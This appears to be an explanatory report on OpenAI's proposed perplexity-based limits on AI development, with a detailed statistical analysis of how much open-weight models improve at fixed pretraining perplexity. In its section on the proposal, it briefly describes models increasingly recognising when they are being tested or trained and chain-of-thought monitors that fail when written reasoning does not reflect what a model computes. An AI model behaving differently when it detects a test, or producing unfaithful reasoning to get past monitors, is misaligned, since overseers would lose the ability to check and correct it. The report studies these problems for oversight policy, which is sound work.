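# How much AI models improve when pretraining perplexity stays fixed, and what that means for OpenAI's proposed limit

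## What did OpenAI propose to limit, and how are perplexity and capability measured?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The lower a model's perplexity on a document, the more probability it gave to the words that actually came next. Researchers have long used perplexity to track a model's progress through the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to help set limits on AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for the developers of the most capable AI systems to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and to promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures for the first time alongside the proposal.

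Developers measure perplexity after a model has learned to predict text but before they train it to do much else. Much of what makes a finished system useful comes later, so the proposal raises the question of how much finished AI systems would still improve if models stopped getting better at prediction. Vladimir Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) would improve at roughly half their usual pace.

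### From raw text to a finished system

Pretraining is the first stage of training, and it produces the base model. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, often whole common words and sometimes fragments of rarer ones. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

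A base model continues text, which doesn't always make it helpful. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer or more questions of the same kind, because documents that contain one exam question usually contain others.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers usually fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers first, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a task has a checkable result, such as a number or a program that must pass tests, a computer can do the grading, so the developer can run the process at very large scale. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, come largely from this kind of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,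 credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and was responding to Pachocki.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and a way to act. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it suggests that post-training only brings out abilities the base model already had, and researchers dispute whether that is true of reinforcement learning.

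Some gains need little or no further training. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, for example on longer reasoning or repeated attempts at a problem. Elicitation is a looser term for getting more out of a trained model through better prompts, tools, light fine-tuning or extra test-time compute. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. When developers apply any of these techniques to an existing base model, the base model's perplexity doesn't change, because they measured it beforehand.

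### Log-perplexity

The quantity that OpenAI published, and that most of the debate concerns, is the logarithm of perplexity. For a text of N tokens, write p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) for the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. Then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}$$

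Researchers also call log-perplexity cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss, or just loss. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate", to which this example adds invented probabilities and treats each word as one token. Given "I", a model assigns "really" a probability of 0.05. Given "I really", it assigns "like" 0.30. Given "I really like", it assigns "chocolate" only 0.02, because a person might like many things. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.20 and 3.91. Their average, 2.70, is the log-perplexity, and the perplexity is e to that power, about 15. This means the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. If a better model doubled the probability of "chocolate" to 0.04 and left the others unchanged, the log-perplexity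 would fall to 2.47.

The same number also measures compression. Claude Shannon's work on information theory showed that a token with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits with a well-designed code, so a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it well. Pachocki relies on this equivalence in his essay, where he argues that models' intelligence comes from one simple and poorly understood process, training a compressor on a very large corpus, and that the many techniques developers use mostly harness that intelligence.

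Log-perplexity and accuracy are related, but even before post-training, a model with lower (better) log-perplexity can give fewer correct answers. For example, a model might rank the right token first in nine cases out of ten, with probability 0.9 each time, but give the right token only 0.001 in the tenth. Its log-perplexity is 0.79. A less confident model that ranks the right token first in only eight cases, with probability 0.6, and gives it 0.3 in the other two scores 0.65. The first model scores worse, despite being right more often, because it gave the right token so little probability in its one error. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses such cases in general and finds that a more confident new model gets better perplexity than an old one only if its accuracy has risen commensurately. The effect may well be small across large models and long texts. Still,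 perplexity measures the probabilities a model assigns to a particular text, and showing how closely it tracks capability requires separate evidence.

Perplexity depends heavily on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's figures cover 13 base models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes them as coming from a fixed set of data from the company's own codebase, held out of training so that a model cannot score well by having memorised it. The values run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, to under 0.8 for the newest model, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). That news report calls them perplexity scores, which is a common mistake. They must be log-perplexities, because a perplexity can never be lower than 1, its value when every prediction is certain and correct.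 They are far below the 2.70 of the chocolate sentence because program code, with a long stretch of earlier code to go on, is much more predictable than a remark about food.

### Why scores per token mislead

The formula divides by the number of tokens, which varies between model families for the same text. Each family has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and different vocabularies produce different numbers of tokens.

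Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text, which is about 1,000 characters in plain English. The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens, and the model averages 0.80 nats per token. The second model's tokenizer splits it into 300 tokens, and that model averages 0.70. The second model scores better per token but worse over the whole text, with a total of 300 × 0.70 = 210 nats compared with 250 × 0.80 = 200 for the first.

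| | Tokens in 1,000 bytes | Nats per token | Total nats | Nats per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
| Second model | 300 | 0.70 | 210 | 0.210 |

The first model predicted the text better. It could compress the 1,000 bytes to about 36 bytes, while the second model would need about 38. The second model's tokenizer made it look better than it was by splitting the text into smaller pieces. Smaller pieces are easier to guess on average, because the end of a long word is nearly certain once the model has seen the beginning, and each easy guess lowers the average.

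*Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of machine-learning notes, lists a weakness of the metric: changing the vocabulary size alone can reduce perplexity. Normalising by a quantity that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes, avoids this problem. Ivanov similarly made log-perplexities independent of the tokenizer before comparing models from different developers.

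Within hours of Pachocki's essay, David Manheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models therefore get lower scores per token, and a naive comparison would place them significantly closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's models of the same quality. In the example above, a limit of 0.75 nats per token would forbid the second model and allow the first, even though the first predicts text better. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that OpenAI had made no specific proposal yet and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. Manheim granted that the phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for the adjustment. He still objected that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why the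 rule needs fixing before it is fair.

The OpenAI staff are right about the arithmetic, since anyone who has the text and both tokenizers can make the correction with one division. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reported a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that even OpenAI's own published series might not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing by bytes also doesn't correct for the choice of text. A score on OpenAI's code depends on both the model and the code, so a rival that cannot run its models on the same code cannot place them on the scale. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. That seems likely,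 but until somebody builds it, a limit stated as a number on OpenAI's chart binds only OpenAI in any clear sense.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring how much finished systems improve also requires a measure of what they can do. This is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark is informative for only a limited time, because early models all score near zero and later models all score near the top. A comparison across several years therefore has to combine many benchmarks, even though any given model hasn't been tested on most of them.

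Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single numerical scale. It borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational testing so that they could compare students who had sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

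$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly expected scores rise with ECI. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models sharply within a narrow ECI range, but is of little use for comparing models that are all far above or all far below that range.

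Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. Its Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each. If a model that does well on many benchmarks does badly on one, the fit raises that benchmark's estimated difficulty. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or computing budgets, so ECI can be plotted against time without an assumption about time already built into the scores.

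The formula fixes only differences in capability, so Epoch AI sets the scale using two models. It stretches and shifts the fitted values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum. Epoch describes it as linear, meaning that a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, while the absolute values mean nothing by themselves. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR evaluates AI models, and its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Slopes in points per year depend on the arbitrary unit, but the unit cancels in a ratio of two slopes, so Ivanov's comparison of two rates of improvement would not depend on the choice of anchors.

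Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the index. Epoch runs some of the tests itself, takes other scores from independent leaderboards, and uses developers' own reports for older tests. Before calculating the index, Epoch rescales multiple-choice results so that the score expected from random guessing, 25% on a test with four options, becomes zero. If a known share of a benchmark's questions are faulty, Epoch also lowers the score that counts as full marks. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers, so a raw score of 57% there counts as full marks. Epoch leaves out any model without at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since results near the extremes give little information about its capability.

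Many models can be run at different settings, especially for how long they reason before answering, so the same model can have several scores on one benchmark. Epoch AI keeps the highest score to capture the upper end of what the model can do. A reasoning model's ECI therefore reflects its base model, its post-training and a generous amount of test-time compute. When two models have equally good base models but different ECI scores, the difference reflects everything that happened after pretraining, and the ECI cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of test-time compute.

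The index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it is built from. Developers can train with particular tests in mind, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than others. Developers may also report only flattering results, although Epoch's own tests and outside leaderboards reduce the effect. A model that excels in one narrow field can get a low score. Epoch also refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so a model's score may change slightly even if that model hasn't been retested. The index is still usable for comparing trends, but the possible inflation of open-weight models' scores matters because those are the models whose perplexity outsiders can measure.

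### What Pachocki proposed

The essay appeared on November 22, 2026. Its central paragraph, which Manheim reproduced in full, starts from the claim that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. If so, developers could use a measure based on perplexity as a shared benchmark for general intelligence, and it would keep working however much of the development AI itself did. A limit on computing power lacks this advantage because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computation. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thought perplexity was the better quantity to control for that reason.

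OpenAI's log-perplexity figures have been falling faster since early 2026, and on this trend Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not claim to know what those capabilities will be and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. If the figures are in nats per token, a model in this range gives the correct next token of OpenAI's code a probability of about one half, in the geometric mean, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. At 0.99, the probability was 37%. One half has no special mathematical significance as a threshold, and the forecast rests on extrapolation alone.

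Over the same period, Pachocki expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to degrade further, and models to recognise more often that they are in a test or in training. The proposal is a response to this, and it has two parts. First, by the time anyone first uses such models, leading developers should have established shared norms for evaluating them and for attacking each other's safety cases (the arguments a company uses to try to show that a system is safe). Second, developers should commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and should not cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone".

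Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Such monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of bad intentions or forbidden shortcuts. They work only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is computing. The first limit would specify the metric, the threshold and what developers must achieve before exceeding it. Later limits would do the same, and together they would set the pace of development.

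Pachocki expects new capabilities in the window of 0.68 to 0.70, but the essay does not propose that window as the limit. As Stanciuc reported, Pachocki did not say where the first limit should sit or when it should take effect. Larsen and colleagues point out that the essay does not name an adjudicator either. Kaplan understood the proposal as a commitment that each laboratory could make on its own. Much of the later argument has therefore been about a simple perplexity limit, under which developers will not train base models below an agreed log-perplexity until they meet a stated safety condition. The words "and other measurements" could cover a great deal that this simple version leaves out, including post-training, but nobody at OpenAI has said which measurements they refer to.

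OpenAI's leadership took up the idea at once. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while, and presented the discussion of perplexity as a way to further the White House Accords, under which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards. On November 30, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman followed with their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. It gives keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes the essay's two principles in a short commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026). There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards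 before progressing past each successive threshold. OpenAI's essay refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring such progress. Downes considers all this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh on the second principle, which would stop a developer that could not show its safeguards, but an evolving limit with no initial value does not yet rule anything out.

Pachocki's essay names four difficulties with the idea, which Larsen and colleagues list. Comparing laboratories is hard, for the reasons already given about tokenizers and text. The metric is also detached from evaluations that people could act on. A security team cannot tell from a log-perplexity of 0.70 whether a model can break into a power company's network. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of AI for more than two decades, made the same point more sharply in a remark that Mowshowitz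 quotes, saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. The lowest achievable log-perplexity is also unknown. Some of what people write is unpredictable for any model, so log-perplexity on a given text cannot fall to zero, and without knowing the minimum, one cannot say how much further it can fall.

Perplexity's detachment from evaluations and its unknown floor both make it hard to say when a limit should begin. This doesn't much trouble Larsen and colleagues, who believe that developers should slow down now. It is a more serious problem for readers who are undecided about the timing, because a perplexity score doesn't help them choose a date.

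The remaining problem is that the metric does not account for advances outside pretraining. A developer could comply with a perplexity limit by keeping one base model for years and spending its whole research budget on reinforcement learning, test-time compute and better harnesses. Mowshowitz judged that a measure of pretraining alone misses "at least half the picture". That was an impression, but open-weight models allow a rough measurement, because outsiders can compute the log-perplexity of their base models and look up the ECI of the finished systems.

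## How did the open-weight analysis arrive at 52%?

The 52% is a ratio of two rates. Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, estimated that reasoning models gain 6.9 ECI points a year when their base models predict text equally well. The best open-weight reasoning models at each date gain 13.3 points a year overall, and 6.9 divided by 13.3 is 52%. Estimating the 6.9 took most of the work because developers keep improving their base models. Ivanov had to compare finished models whose base models differed and statistically remove the effect of that difference.

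### The sample

Ivanov took every reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model. The second condition excluded nearly all closed models, as well as open-weight models whose developers published only the finished version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Twenty models met both conditions. Ivanov then dropped DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the machine. Measuring a model's log-perplexity means running it over the text with all its parameters in memory, and a trillion parameters take up about a terabyte at one byte each.

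The remaining 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The oldest is almost certainly DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, because no other open-weight reasoning model from January 2025 appears in the scores Epoch AI used in a September 2026 trend analysis.

The wide range of sizes helps separate the effect of the base model from the effect of everything else that changed over time. These effects would be impossible to separate if each new model had a better base model than the last. But developers release small models alongside large ones, and a small model released in 2026 may have a base model no better than that of a much larger one from 2025. Some pairs of Epoch's scores suggest this. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, scored 145.03 in April 2026, about the same as the 235-billion-parameter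 Qwen3 Thinking model from July 2025, at 144.77.

Restricting the sample to reasoning models prevents a one-time gain from making steady progress look faster than it was. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, on December 26, 2024, and released R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base model, 25 days later. In Epoch's September scores, V3 has 133.12 and R1 has 139.72, a gain of 6.6 points from a change of method that a developer makes once. If the sample included both kinds of model, a straight line fitted to the scores would spread that gain over the whole period.

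### Measuring the base models

Ivanov measured log-perplexity on web text, program code and miscellaneous pretraining data, using a separate mix of three datasets for each. Ivanov adjusted all the scores for differences between tokenizers.

All the text is newer than the knowledge cutoff (the date at which training data end) of every model in the sample. Older text would have favoured the newer models. A model from January 2025 cannot have trained on a web page written that spring, but a model from 2026 may have, and would then predict the page partly from memory. This would make its base model look better than it was, so the regression would overstate how much of the newer models' progress came from better prediction and understate progress at fixed log-perplexity.

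Using three mixes also let Ivanov test a criticism of OpenAI's chart. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had objected on X that OpenAI measured perplexity only on code. Developers now emphasize code more in training, so newer models may have improved more at predicting code than at predicting text in general. In Ivanov's analysis, this bias would exaggerate newer base models' gains in prediction more on the code mix than on web text, so the two mixes would give different rates of improvement at fixed log-perplexity.

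All three mixes gave nearly the same rate, and log-perplexities on them correlated strongly. Ivanov concludes that the problem Ord raised doesn't matter much. That is a fair conclusion for these 19 models, but OpenAI's chart covers different models and uses the company's own code.

Log-perplexities on the nine individual datasets also correlated with one another, but not always as strongly. This is a reason to prefer mixes, since a model that happens to have trained on a lot of material resembling one dataset gains less from it when its score also depends on two others. Ivanov has published the code for the analysis but not the scraped text, for copyright reasons. To repeat the measurement, others can ask Ivanov for the original text or scrape the sources again, which may produce slightly different text.

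### The regression

With a log-perplexity, a release date and an ECI score for each model, Ivanov fitted a linear equation:

$$\text{ECI}_i = a + b \times L_i + c \times t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here L is the normalised log-perplexity of model i's base model, t is the post-trained model's release date in years, and ε is the error, the part of the model's score that the equation doesn't predict. The usual way to fit such an equation is to choose the values of a, b and c that minimise the sum of the squared errors.

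The constant a only sets the overall level. The coefficient b is the difference in ECI between two models released on the same day whose base models differ by one unit of log-perplexity. It should be negative, since lower log-perplexity is better. The coefficient c is the fixed-perplexity trend, which is the difference in ECI between two models released a year apart whose base models have the same log-perplexity.

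As an example with invented numbers, suppose b is −200 ECI points per nat per byte, and two base models score 0.50 and 0.47 nats per byte. If the finished models came out on the same day, the equation would predict that the one with the better base leads by 200 × 0.03 = 6 points. If that model came out a year after the other, the extra year would add 6.9 points, for a predicted lead of 12.9 points.

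Ivanov used the release date of the finished model because a developer can keep training a base model long after making it. For example, DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, 128 days after the original, and built it on the same base model. In Epoch's September scores, the original R1 has an ECI of 139.72 and the update has 141.97, a gain of 6.4 points a year. That is close to Ivanov's 6.9, but one pair of models is weak evidence, and Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap.

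Pairs with exactly the same base model are rare, so the regression also compares models with different base models, adjusting for log-perplexity. Three steps give the same value of c. The first is to predict each model's ECI from its log-perplexity alone and subtract the prediction from the actual score. The second is to do the same for release date, which shows how much later or earlier each model came out than is typical for a base model of that quality. The third is to fit a line relating the surplus in ECI to the delay in release. The slope of that line is c. On Ivanov's figure, a model released six months later than predicted should score about 3.5 points higher than predicted.

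The equation fits the data well, with an R² of 0.90, so log-perplexity and release date together account for 90% of the variance in ECI among the 19 models. With so few models, some of that fit comes from having three adjustable numbers, but the standard correction only lowers R² to about 0.89. A high R² is also easier to reach with this sample because it includes models with 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, which differ greatly in capability, and log-perplexity should capture much of that difference. R² measures the fit of the whole equation, so judging the fixed-perplexity trend requires looking at the interval around c.

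Ivanov estimates that c is 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. With 19 models and three fitted numbers, the textbook formula puts each end of the interval 2.12 standard errors from the estimate. If Ivanov used that formula, the standard error is about 1 point a year and the estimate is roughly seven standard errors above zero. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the finding that open-weight models kept improving at fixed log-perplexity. The size of the improvement is much less certain, since the top of the interval is nearly twice the bottom.

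Release date stands in for everything other than log-perplexity that changed between January 2025 and July 2026. The obvious candidates are better post-training and more test-time compute, but c would also include any increase in how much developers train for particular benchmarks.

### The open-weight frontier

To interpret a gain of 6.9 points a year, readers need to know how fast the models were improving overall. Ivanov estimated that rate from open-weight models alone, with the method Epoch AI uses for its frontier trend.

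Epoch AI keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier model and fits a straight line to them. The slope of this line is the frontier trend. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the index 500 times from randomly resampled data (bootstrapping), each time finding the frontier again and refitting the line. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the 500 slopes form a 90% interval, which is probably why Ivanov gives a 90% interval for the frontier but a 95% interval for the regression.

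The analysis counts only open-weight models that set a record. For 2025, in Epoch's September scores, the series starts with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 139.72 in January. Qwen3-235B-A22B, released in April, missed the record by 0.08 points, so it does not count. Records followed from the updated R1 (141.97), Qwen3 Thinking (144.77), DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (144.99) and Kimi K2 Thinking (146.11), from the Chinese company Moonshot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August, fell short of the record with 140.69.

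Small revisions to the index can change this list. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis, Qwen3 Thinking scored 145.26, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.66 and Kimi K2 Thinking 145.05, so neither of the later models would have set a record. Ivanov left DeepSeek V4 Pro out of the regression, but this is unlikely to have affected the frontier. Epoch's September data put it at 149.24, below Kimi K2.6 at 151.00, which Moonshot had released four days earlier.

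Ivanov's line for open-weight models in the reasoning era rises 13.3 points a year (90% CI 11.6–14.9). A line through the five record-setters of 2025 listed above rises only about 8 points a year, so most of the steepness must come from 2026, unless later revisions to the scores explain it. Epoch's data show faster gains in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi models rose from 148.22 in January (K2.5) to 157.33 in July (K3).

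The open-weight analysis covers only the reasoning era, following Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). That report fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted later models left out of the fit. On three of the measures, including the ECI, the best overall choice was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

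In the September update, Epoch AI put the trend at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so its rate of improvement should be compared with the faster trend, which covers the same period. Dividing 6.9 by the older rate of 6 would give 115%, which is meaningless because the two rates come from different periods.

### From two rates to a percentage

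The choice of denominator changes the answer more than any choice of text did. Ivanov reports that Epoch's trend for the whole frontier, open and closed, is 16.6 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by that gives about 42%. In practice, the whole frontier is closed, since all 13 record-setters on Epoch's September list of reasoning models are closed. The 42% is therefore the ratio of open-weight progress at fixed log-perplexity to progress among the best closed models, while the 52% is its ratio to overall progress among open-weight models.

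The 52% is the better answer to Ivanov's question of how much of a group's normal progress continues when its base models stop getting better at prediction. On these figures, open-weight developers as a group progress 3.3 points a year more slowly than the closed frontier. If they also progress more slowly at fixed log-perplexity, dividing their 6.9 points a year by the closed frontier's rate would make the share look too small. Calculating the closed frontier's share would require closed models' own rate of progress at fixed log-perplexity, which outsiders cannot calculate because they lack the base models.

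The rate of 16.6 points a year is newer than the 14 in Epoch's September analysis. Record-setting models released since then may have steepened the trend line. Epoch has also changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), and the September analysis used the older bootstrap method. With 14 as the denominator, the ratio would be 49%. These differences are a reason to take both rates from the same version of the index, since a revision that stretches the scores of recent models would raise both.

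The uncertainty in the 13.3 also makes the ratio more uncertain. If Ivanov had treated the open-weight frontier trend as exactly known, dividing the ends of the regression's interval by it would have given 36% to 68%. The published interval is wider, at 35% to 75%.

| Points a year at fixed log-perplexity | Frontier trend, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 (central estimate) | 13.3 (open-weight, central estimate) | 52% |
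| 4.8 (low end) | 13.3 | 36% |
| 9.0 (high end) | 13.3 | 68% |
| 4.8 (low end) | 14.9 (high end) | 32% |
| 9.0 (high end) | 11.6 (low end) | 78% |
| 6.9 | 16.6 (whole frontier, from Ivanov) | 42% |
| 6.9 | 14 (whole frontier, September 2026) | 49% |

Pairing the least favourable ends of the two intervals gives 32% to 78%, which is too wide, because both estimates are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions at once. A standard approximation for the ratio R of two independent estimates, n and d, combines their relative errors:

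$$\left(\frac{\sigma_R}{R}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\sigma_n}{n}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_d}{d}\right)^2$$

The relative standard error is about 16% for the 6.9 and 8% for the 13.3, which combine to about 17% for the ratio. This gives a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 69%. This approximation is symmetric even though the uncertainty of a ratio is asymmetric. Lowering the frontier trend from 13.3 to 11.6 raises the ratio by about 8 percentage points, while raising the trend to 14.9 lowers it by about 6, which helps explain why Ivanov's interval extends further above 52% than below it. About four fifths of the combined variance comes from the regression, so adding more models with measurable base models would narrow the interval far more than a better estimate of the frontier.

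The difference between the two rates, 6.4 points a year, is roughly what better base models contributed. In the regression's terms, yearly progress along the frontier should equal c plus b times the yearly change in log-perplexity. The two may not match exactly, because Ivanov estimated c from all 19 models, large and small, and fitted the frontier line separately to the record-setters.

The 52% figure also applies only to progress measured in ECI points. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, other quantities people care about may not be linear in ECI. If 5 points still meant a doubling of METR's time horizon, the fixed-perplexity rate of 6.9 points a year would multiply the length of task that models can complete by about 2.6 each year, and the frontier rate of 13.3 points would multiply it by about 6.3. Task length would double about half as often at fixed perplexity, but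 the gap would widen quickly, with factors of about 7 and 40 after two years. Ivanov's conclusion that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to closed models, also refers to speed in ECI points.

### Changing the method

Ivanov ran ablations, which repeat the analysis with some of its choices changed. Simple changes, such as using a different text mix, did not change the main result much.

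More aggressive changes moved the estimate further. Ivanov gives the example of restricting the sample to one laboratory's models. This is a useful test because laboratories differ in their training data, how they post-train their models and how hard they train for benchmarks. If laboratories with stronger post-training happened to release their models later, the full sample would show a rise over time even if no laboratory had improved. Restricting the sample to one laboratory largely rules out that explanation.

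Restricting the analysis to one laboratory makes the sample much smaller. Six models, for example, would leave only three degrees of freedom after Ivanov fitted a, b and c, compared with 16 in the full sample. A 95% interval would then extend 3.18 standard errors each way, up from 2.12, and the standard error would normally be larger too. Ivanov reports that 52% stayed inside the error bars of every ablation. This supports the figure for the simple changes, where the estimate hardly moved, but it is a weak test for a single laboratory, because an interval that wide could include both 52% and rates that would lead to quite different conclusions about a perplexity limit.

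## How far can the 52% estimate be trusted?

Ivanov's interval of 35% to 75% covers only chance variation and assumes that the regression equation is right and its inputs are accurate. The estimate probably also contains several errors that a larger sample of models would not remove, and most of those with a predictable direction make it too high. The true share is therefore more likely to be below 52% than above it, though nobody has measured how far below.

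### What release date stands in for

Release date in the regression stands in for everything except log-perplexity that changed over the period, so its coefficient of 6.9 points a year can't be attributed to better post-training alone. In posts about earlier reasoning models, Ord (2025) split the improvement over the base model into a direct boost from reinforcement learning and a further boost from letting the model reason for longer. Longer reasoning accounted for 82%, 63% and 92% of the gain on the benchmarks Ord examined. The two boosts are hard to separate completely because reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning possible, but either would raise the date coefficient.

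Some of the 6.9 points may come from pretraining. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that models score higher on a benchmark when the frequencies of single words in their pretraining corpus match those in the benchmark more closely. If a developer replaced some of the web pages in its corpus with textbook problems, the new base model might predict news articles and program code no better than the old one, yet score higher on science exams. The regression would count that gain as progress at fixed log-perplexity, although it came from pretraining.

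This mixture of causes matters little when judging a perplexity limit, because the limit would permit longer reasoning, a more exam-like corpus and better post-training alike, provided that measured log-perplexity didn't fall. But it makes the 52% unsuitable for estimating how much a separate rule on post-training would achieve.

One likely confounder makes the estimate too low. Developers probably put more post-training into their flagship models than into small ones released at the same time, and the flagships also have the best base models. The regression therefore attributes some of the gains from extra post-training to the better base, which makes the perplexity coefficient too large and the date coefficient too small. Under a limit, developers could apply that extra post-training to any base model they already had. Comparing only models of similar size would reduce the problem, but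 the sample of 19 contains few close matches.

### Noise in log-perplexity

Random errors in the ECI scores mostly widen the regression's interval. Random errors in log-perplexity are more serious, because they bias both coefficients.

Some base models have good measured log-perplexities partly because the test text happened to suit them. A given difference between two measurements therefore corresponds, on average, to a smaller real difference, so the regression underestimates how much a better base model raises scores. Because later models also tend to have better base models, the regression attributes some of this effect to release date, and the date coefficient comes out too high.

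Write g for the true yearly gain at fixed log-perplexity, P for the yearly gain from better base models, and λ for the fraction of the perplexity effect that the regression captures. Then

$$c = g + (1-\lambda)P, \qquad \text{total trend} = g + P$$

If the 19 models as a group improved at 13.3 points a year, the same rate as the frontier, and the regression captures 80% of the perplexity effect, the two equations become 6.9 = g + 0.2P and 13.3 = g + P. These assumptions are illustrative and don't come from Ivanov's data. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 6.4 = 0.8P, so P is 8.0 and g is 5.3. The true share would be 5.3 divided by 13.3, or 40%.

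| Fraction of the perplexity effect captured | Gain from better base models (P) | Gain at fixed log-perplexity (g) | Share of 13.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4 | 6.9 | 52% |
| 90% | 7.1 | 6.2 | 47% |
| 80% | 8.0 | 5.3 | 40% |
| 70% | 9.1 | 4.2 | 31% |
| 48% | 13.3 | 0 | 0% |

The fraction captured depends on how large the noise is compared with the genuine differences between base models released at about the same time:

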